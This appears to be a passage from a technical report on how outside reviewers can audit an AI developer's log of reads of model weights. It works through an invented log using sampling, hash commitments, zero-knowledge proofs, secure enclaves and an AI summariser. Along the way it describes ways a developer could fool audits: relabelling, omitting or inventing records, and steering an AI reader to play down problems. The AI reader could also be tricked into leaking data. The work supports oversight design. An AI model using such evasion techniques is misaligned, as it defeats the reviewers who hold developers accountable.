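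One bad record refutes the claim but may not reveal the pattern. A sample of 557 has about a 74% chance of including two or more of eng-212's 18 unapproved reads. After finding one unapproved read, the reviewer should ask for every read by that account.

### When to draw the sample and from which group

The reviewer must choose the sample after the developer has committed to the log. A developer that knew beforehand which 557 records the reviewer would open could make sure those were clean and leave the other 3,443 as they were. Predictable sampling is nearly as bad. Chalkias and colleagues warn that a company could learn from earlier audits which customers seldom check their balances and leave those balances out next time. A reviewer who always opened reads from the last week of the quarter would give a developer the same opportunity.

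Random numbers from a public source, such as a lottery draw held after the developer publishes the top value, would solve this. They would also protect the developer by showing that the reviewer hadn't picked records to embarrass it. Outsiders could repeat the selection to confirm that both sides had followed it.

The reviewer also has to know who decided which records belong to the group. Suppose the developer labels eng-212's 18 night reads as automated. The human group then has 3,982 reads, of which only 2 are bad, and a sample of 557 has about a 26% chance of including either. The reviewer would need to open about 160,000 records in the automated group to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 18.

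To make such relabelling harder, the developer and reviewer can agree on a rule before the quarter begins, such as counting every read by an account on the staff list as human. The developer would also commit to the staff list, which the reviewer could compare with payroll records. Labelling eng-212's reads as automated would then be false, and the developer couldn't defend it as a judgment call. The software should also label each read as it logs it, because nobody at the developer knows at that point which reads will look bad later.

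### What commitments cannot fix

A commitment covers only the records the developer put into the log. If the developer never recorded eng-212's 18 reads, every proof still verifies, and the reviewer needs evidence from outside the log to notice the gap.

Signed receipts could provide some of that evidence. In Certificate Transparency, a log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, and anyone who has the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. A developer's storage system could send a signed receipt to every machine that reads the weights. A reviewer could collect receipts from staff laptops and check that the log contains the matching reads. This would reveal missing records of reads by honest staff, but not of reads by a thief, who would not hand over the receipts.

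The developer can also commit to false records. If its software writes an invented approval number into the record of each of eng-212's reads before hashing it, the proofs will still verify. Chalkias and colleagues describe a related problem at exchanges, where customers who dispute a balance have no cryptographic evidence because the balance is just a number in the company's database. They suggest that both sides sign each transaction. For the access log, the developer could have the approving manager sign each approval and could commit to the approvals in a separate tree. The top values published in May would then not cover an approval invented in June.

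The longer a developer waits to commit to the log, the more time it has to edit it. If the developer publishes a top value only at the end of June, it has 47 days to change the log's entries for 14 May. If it publishes hourly, it has at most an hour. A log that is slow to add records creates a similar opportunity for abuse. Laurie and colleagues calculate that someone could use a wrongly issued certificate for up to twice the log's permitted delay before anyone could inspect it. A reviewer should therefore ask how soon the record of a read enters the tree, as well as how often the developer publishes the top value.

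A commitment also cannot force the developer to open anything. The developer may refuse, or say that it has lost the record or the random value. Crosby and Wallach considered it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from destroying records in its own custody, and aimed only to detect the destruction. The reviewer would still know which record was missing and could report that the developer had failed to open it. The developer is less likely to accidentally lose the random values if it generates them all from one secret key and keeps a secure backup of the key.

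Finally, the tree has no effect on how the developer describes the log. The developer could commit every hour, open every record the reviewer asked for, and still begin its report with the 99.998% figure. To prevent this, the reviewer can have the developer publish the agreed definitions and the form's wording with the quarter's first top value, before either side knows the results.

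## Answering questions about a log the reviewer never sees

A reviewer who checks a committed log by opening records sees a little more of it each time. Newer methods could let the reviewer check an answer without seeing any records. The developer can prove mathematically that the answer is correct, run the reviewer's search in a sealed area of a processor, or have an AI system read the log and report only its findings. No developer seems to have tried any of these on a weight-access log. One question about the invented log is enough to compare them: how many reads by people had no approved request? The true answer is 20.

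### Proving the count

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can convince the reviewer that the answer is 20 without revealing anything else about the records. The developer first writes the search as a fixed calculation that applies the same steps to every record. For each record, p is 1 if a person made the read and 0 if a machine did, and n is 1 if the record has no approved request and 0 if it has one. Multiplying p by n gives 1 only for an unapproved human read, and s is the running total of these products.

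| Record | p | n | p × n | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated service, no individual approval | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineer, approved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| eng-212 at 02:17, not approved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Automated service, no individual approval | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The developer fills in this table for all 1,048,576 records and keeps it secret. It then has to prove that every row follows the rule sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ × nᵢ, that p and n match the committed records, and that the last total is 20.

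*PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2024) describes a database that produces such proofs. The software turns each column into a polynomial, a formula whose value at each row's position is the entry in that row. The developer commits to the polynomials before a random number determines the point at which it must reveal their values. A certain equation between the polynomials holds at every point if all the rows follow the rule, but at no more than a few million points if even one row breaks it. There are more than 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, so a false total has practically no chance of passing. Random values mixed into the columns prevent the reviewer from using the revealed values to reconstruct the records.

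*ZKSQL* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system in which the developer's and reviewer's computers exchange messages. It is designed so that the reviewer learns only the answer, the names and types of the fields, and the number of records in each table. The exchange proves the answer only to the reviewer who takes part, whereas a PoneglyphDB proof is a single file that anyone can check. A developer with 45 customers and government bodies to satisfy could therefore send the same file to all of them.

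### What the developer must commit to

Both systems need a different kind of commitment to the log than the tree of SHA-256 hashes. A developer that already publishes the tree's top value would have to publish a second commitment and show that both cover the same records. Otherwise it could answer questions from a copy of the log that omits eng-212's night reads. Gu and colleagues rely on an auditor, trusted by both sides, who reads the raw database and confirms that it is authentic and matches the commitment. At least one outsider therefore still sees the log, though an accounting firm could do this check for every reviewer.

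The developer must also commit to the approvals, or it could invent 20 new ones before answering. If the approvals are in a separate ticketing system, the calculation has to match each human read with a ticket.

To match two tables in ZKSQL, the developer proves that each matched pair shares the same approval number, that both halves come from the committed tables, and that no leftover read has a partner among the leftover tickets. The query can also require the approval to come before the read. In one query that Li and colleagues timed, two such matches took 57% of the time, while the simple filters took 3%.

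The developer can speed up the matching by revealing a little more. ZKSQL keeps rejected records as dummy rows to hide how many pass each filter, and this slowed one query twelvefold. If the developer has already published that people made 4,000 reads, it reveals nothing new by dropping the other 1,044,576 records before the matching starts.

### How long a proof takes

Researchers usually measure these systems with TPC-H, a standard set of business queries. The row counts below are for the largest table in each test.

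| System | Rows | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoneglyphDB, three queries | 60,000 | 161–313 seconds | Under 1 second | 9–30 kB |
| PoneglyphDB, one of the three | 240,000 | 683 seconds | Not given | Not given |
| TruthTable, average | 1 million | 55 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 24 kB |

Li and colleagues tested ZKSQL on the same range of 60,000 to 240,000 rows, and its queries finished in minutes. They considered this practical where the stakes are high, but thought the extra work was probably too great for very large data sets. Their most demanding query needed 69 GB of memory at 240,000 rows.

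The invented log has about 4.4 times as many records as the largest PoneglyphDB test. The time for the query in the second row of the table grew roughly in proportion to the number of records. If that continued, a proof for the invented log would take about 50 minutes and 22 GB of memory on the researchers' server. That query involved sorting, grouping and eight totals, so a simple count might be quicker. An hour's wait would be no problem for a quarterly review. But a log of a billion records would take about 33 days at the same rate, so the developer would have to split it and process the parts in parallel.

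Newer systems are much faster, but they may not keep the log secret. *TruthTable* (Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) presents its system as a way to prove that an answer is correct. A short proof doesn't necessarily hide the data behind it, so proving an answer about a secret log may take longer than 55 seconds. Space and Time claims that its *Proof of SQL* can prove queries over more than a million rows in under a second on graphics processors. Its documentation describes a zero-knowledge prover, but the company has also written that the system "is not a ZKP", since it isn't trying to hide the data. New data also pass through the verifier on their way to the database, so a reviewer who ran the verifier could see the log.

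### Running the search in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs a program on data that the machine's operator can't read. The processor can also sign a record of which program it ran. Engineers call this record an attestation, although it has nothing to do with an accountant's attestation report. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to run safety tests on AI models, and their procedure would suit a log with few changes:

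1. The reviewer writes a short program that counts unapproved human reads and outputs a single number. The developer reads the program and approves it.
2. The enclave loads the program and creates an encryption key. The processor signs a hash of the loaded software together with the key, and both sides check the signature.
3. The developer encrypts the log with that key and sends it in.
4. The program rebuilds the log's hash tree, compares the top value with the published one, and counts the reads.
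5. The processor signs a statement that links the program, the top value and the answer, 20.

Without the comparison in step 4, the developer could submit a log with 18 reads missing and get a genuine signature on the wrong answer. Rebuilding the tree takes about two million hashes, which an ordinary processor can compute in seconds.

The reviewer can write the enclave's search in ordinary code, whereas a zero-knowledge proof requires someone to translate the search into equations. The code can also search for parts of words, which ZKSQL and PoneglyphDB both left out of their tests.

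Enclaves are also affordable for this work. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small language model in one at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Running the model on processor cores alone raised the cost about 22-fold, but a log search doesn't need a graphics processor. The enclave slowed the work by only about 10%. It roughly doubled the cost mainly because it required a larger machine, which rented for 38 cents an hour.

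The reviewer has to trust the company that makes the enclave, because a signature is reliable only if the hardware that produces it is secure. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclaves. Attackers have inferred secrets from side effects such as timing, disturbed processors to cause errors, and interfered with how processors address memory. Manufacturers fix many of these flaws. An attestation identifies the loaded software, so a reviewer can reject versions known to be vulnerable.

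Where the enclave runs determines which failure matters more. If it runs in the developer's building, a flaw is unlikely to expose the log to anyone new, but the developer has the physical access needed to tamper with the answer. If an outside company hosts it, the developer can't easily tamper with it, but a flaw could leak the whole log. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makes of enclave so people can choose which to trust. This makes it harder to pass off a false answer, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the data.

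### The trials with Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). The aim was to test a model without Anthropic seeing the institute's questions or the institute seeing the model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial as the first practical test of its kind between two organisations.

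Neither side risked anything valuable in the trial, which used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology data set in place of the institute's confidential questions. The trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and preparing and approving the computation took the rest, even with everyone on the same call.

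In a log review, those 27 minutes matter more than the computing time. The four searches that led from the unapproved reads to svc-backup would take nearly two hours at 27 minutes each, and probably much longer if the developer's lawyers wanted to read each program first. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock browsers show for secure websites.

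OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later trial with real secrets. AVERI, an auditing institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves on Google's cloud. They couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see their questions or the answers. Since a large developer has put a commercial model's weights in an enclave for an outside test, it is harder to argue that an access log is too sensitive to put in one. However, Google hosted the enclaves itself, and another developer might be less comfortable with an outside host.

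### An AI reader that reports only findings

Brundage and colleagues suggest "AI-powered summarization or analyses" of information that is too sensitive to share directly. They don't work out the details, but an AI system on the developer's premises might have the log, the repair tickets and the staff rota. The reviewer would ask a question in ordinary language, and the system would search the records and reply that 20 human reads had no approval. It might add that one account made 18 of them and that a backup account appeared at the same address, without giving the account's name or the address.

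Only this method, of the three, can reveal something the reviewer didn't ask about. It also requires the most trust, because the reviewer has to trust that the developer gave the system all the records, didn't instruct it to play down problems, and didn't edit the reply. If the developer also trained the system, the reviewer may wonder whether it favours the developer. The developer has to trust that a cleverly worded question won't get the system to disclose names. An insider could also mislead the system by writing a false note in a repair ticket, such as one saying that all night reads by eng-212 are routine.

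An enclave could remove some of these worries. Schnabl and colleagues describe signed statements that link a model, a question and a reply, so a reviewer could confirm which system had answered and that nobody had changed the answer. If the statements also included the instructions and the log's top value, the reviewer could check those too. But the answer could still be wrong, as the AI readers in the Hugging Face investigation showed.

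To check the answers, the reviewer can require a search program for every number in the reply and run it separately in an enclave. The reviewer can also ask for the positions of the records behind a finding and have the developer open one or two against the commitment. A third check is to plant invented exceptions in a copy of the log and count how many the system finds. A system that misses one exception in five has an 11% chance of finding all of ten planted exceptions, but only about a 1% chance of finding all of twenty. The planted records should vary, because a system that detects missing approvals may still miss a backup account on a laptop.

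### What repeated questions reveal

Each of these methods can hide the records behind a single answer, but a reviewer can learn a lot by combining answers. Suppose the developer never reveals addresses but will count the unapproved human reads that meet any condition the reviewer chooses. A network address such as 10.8.41.7 is a string of 32 binary digits. The reviewer asks how many of the 20 reads came from an address whose first digit is 1, then asks the same about each remaining digit. Since eng-212 made 18 of the reads from one address, a count of at least 18 means that address has a 1 in that position, and a count of at most 2 means it has a 0. After 32 questions, the reviewer has the full address.

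A zero-knowledge proof doesn't prevent this, because the address comes from the answers, which are the only thing the proof reveals. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a client could ask for every row in a table. They suggest that the database's owner refuse some questions or use differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer. Their system doesn't include differential privacy, which they expect would make proofs slower.

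Adding noise to the answers doesn't suit this log well. With the simplest method, answering 32 questions instead of one while protecting the records equally well makes the typical error in each answer 32 times as large. An error of about 1 would become about 32, which is more than the true count of 20. Even an error of 1 could hide a theft that took a single read.

A developer can do better by limiting the questions. It could agree to count by account, hour and approval but never by address digit, and cap the number of questions per quarter. Someone has to keep track of the questions, because the enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues describe start each session with empty memory and can't detect that a question is the thirty-second in a series. Several reviewers could also pool their answers.

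To enforce such limits, the developer has to see the questions, which reveals what the reviewer suspects. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer must see the question anyway to do the calculation. A question to an AI reader in an enclave could stay private, but then the developer would have to rely on the AI reader to refuse improper questions. An independent third party could approve the questions instead, but this would add another organisation to trust.

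| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave | AI reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks through repeated questions | Whatever the answers imply together | The same, plus the log itself if the enclave fails | Hardest to limit, because replies are free text |
| Follow-up questions | Yes, with a new calculation and proof each time | Yes, with a new program and approval each time | Yes, within minutes |
| Main cost | Specialist engineering and up to an hour of computing per question | Staff time to approve programs | Checking the replies |
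| Readiness for a log of a million records | Research systems tested on up to 240,000 | Usable hardware, tested on models but not logs | Usable software, but no accepted way to check it |

### Knowing what to ask without browsing

People who favour direct query access can object that all this helps only a reviewer who already knows the right question to ask. A reviewer who received only the number 20 would never have seen the address that led to svc-backup.

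A reviewer can ask about a pattern without knowing the details, so the objection is weaker than it looks. The reviewer could ask how many addresses appear in reads by both a person's account and an automated one. If the answer is 1, the reviewer has found the lead without learning the address or either account's name. In a real network, where many machines can share an address, the answer might be in the hundreds, and the reviewer would need to narrow it down. The reviewer also has to think of the question, but could build a list from past investigations, as the State Department did when it wrote its own rules for searching mailbox logs. Answers to questions about connections may also become easier to prove. *VerfGraph* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge system for graph databases, which store links such as those between accounts and the addresses they use.

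In OpenMined's trial with Anthropic, researchers could write their programs using mock data, which had the same format as the real data but invented contents. A reviewer of a log could use a mock version to learn what the fields mean and test its searches before using any of its permitted questions. But mock data contain only the unusual events that somebody put there, and a developer that had never noticed svc-backup on a laptop wouldn't include it.

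Some things seem discoverable only by browsing, such as the importance of the message board in the Hugging Face investigation. A reviewer could browse a little by reading one week of the original log on the developer's premises and asking about the other twelve weeks through proofs or an enclave. If eng-212's night reads all fell in those twelve weeks, the reviewer would still find them with a count by account and hour. That count might miss something stranger that happened only once.
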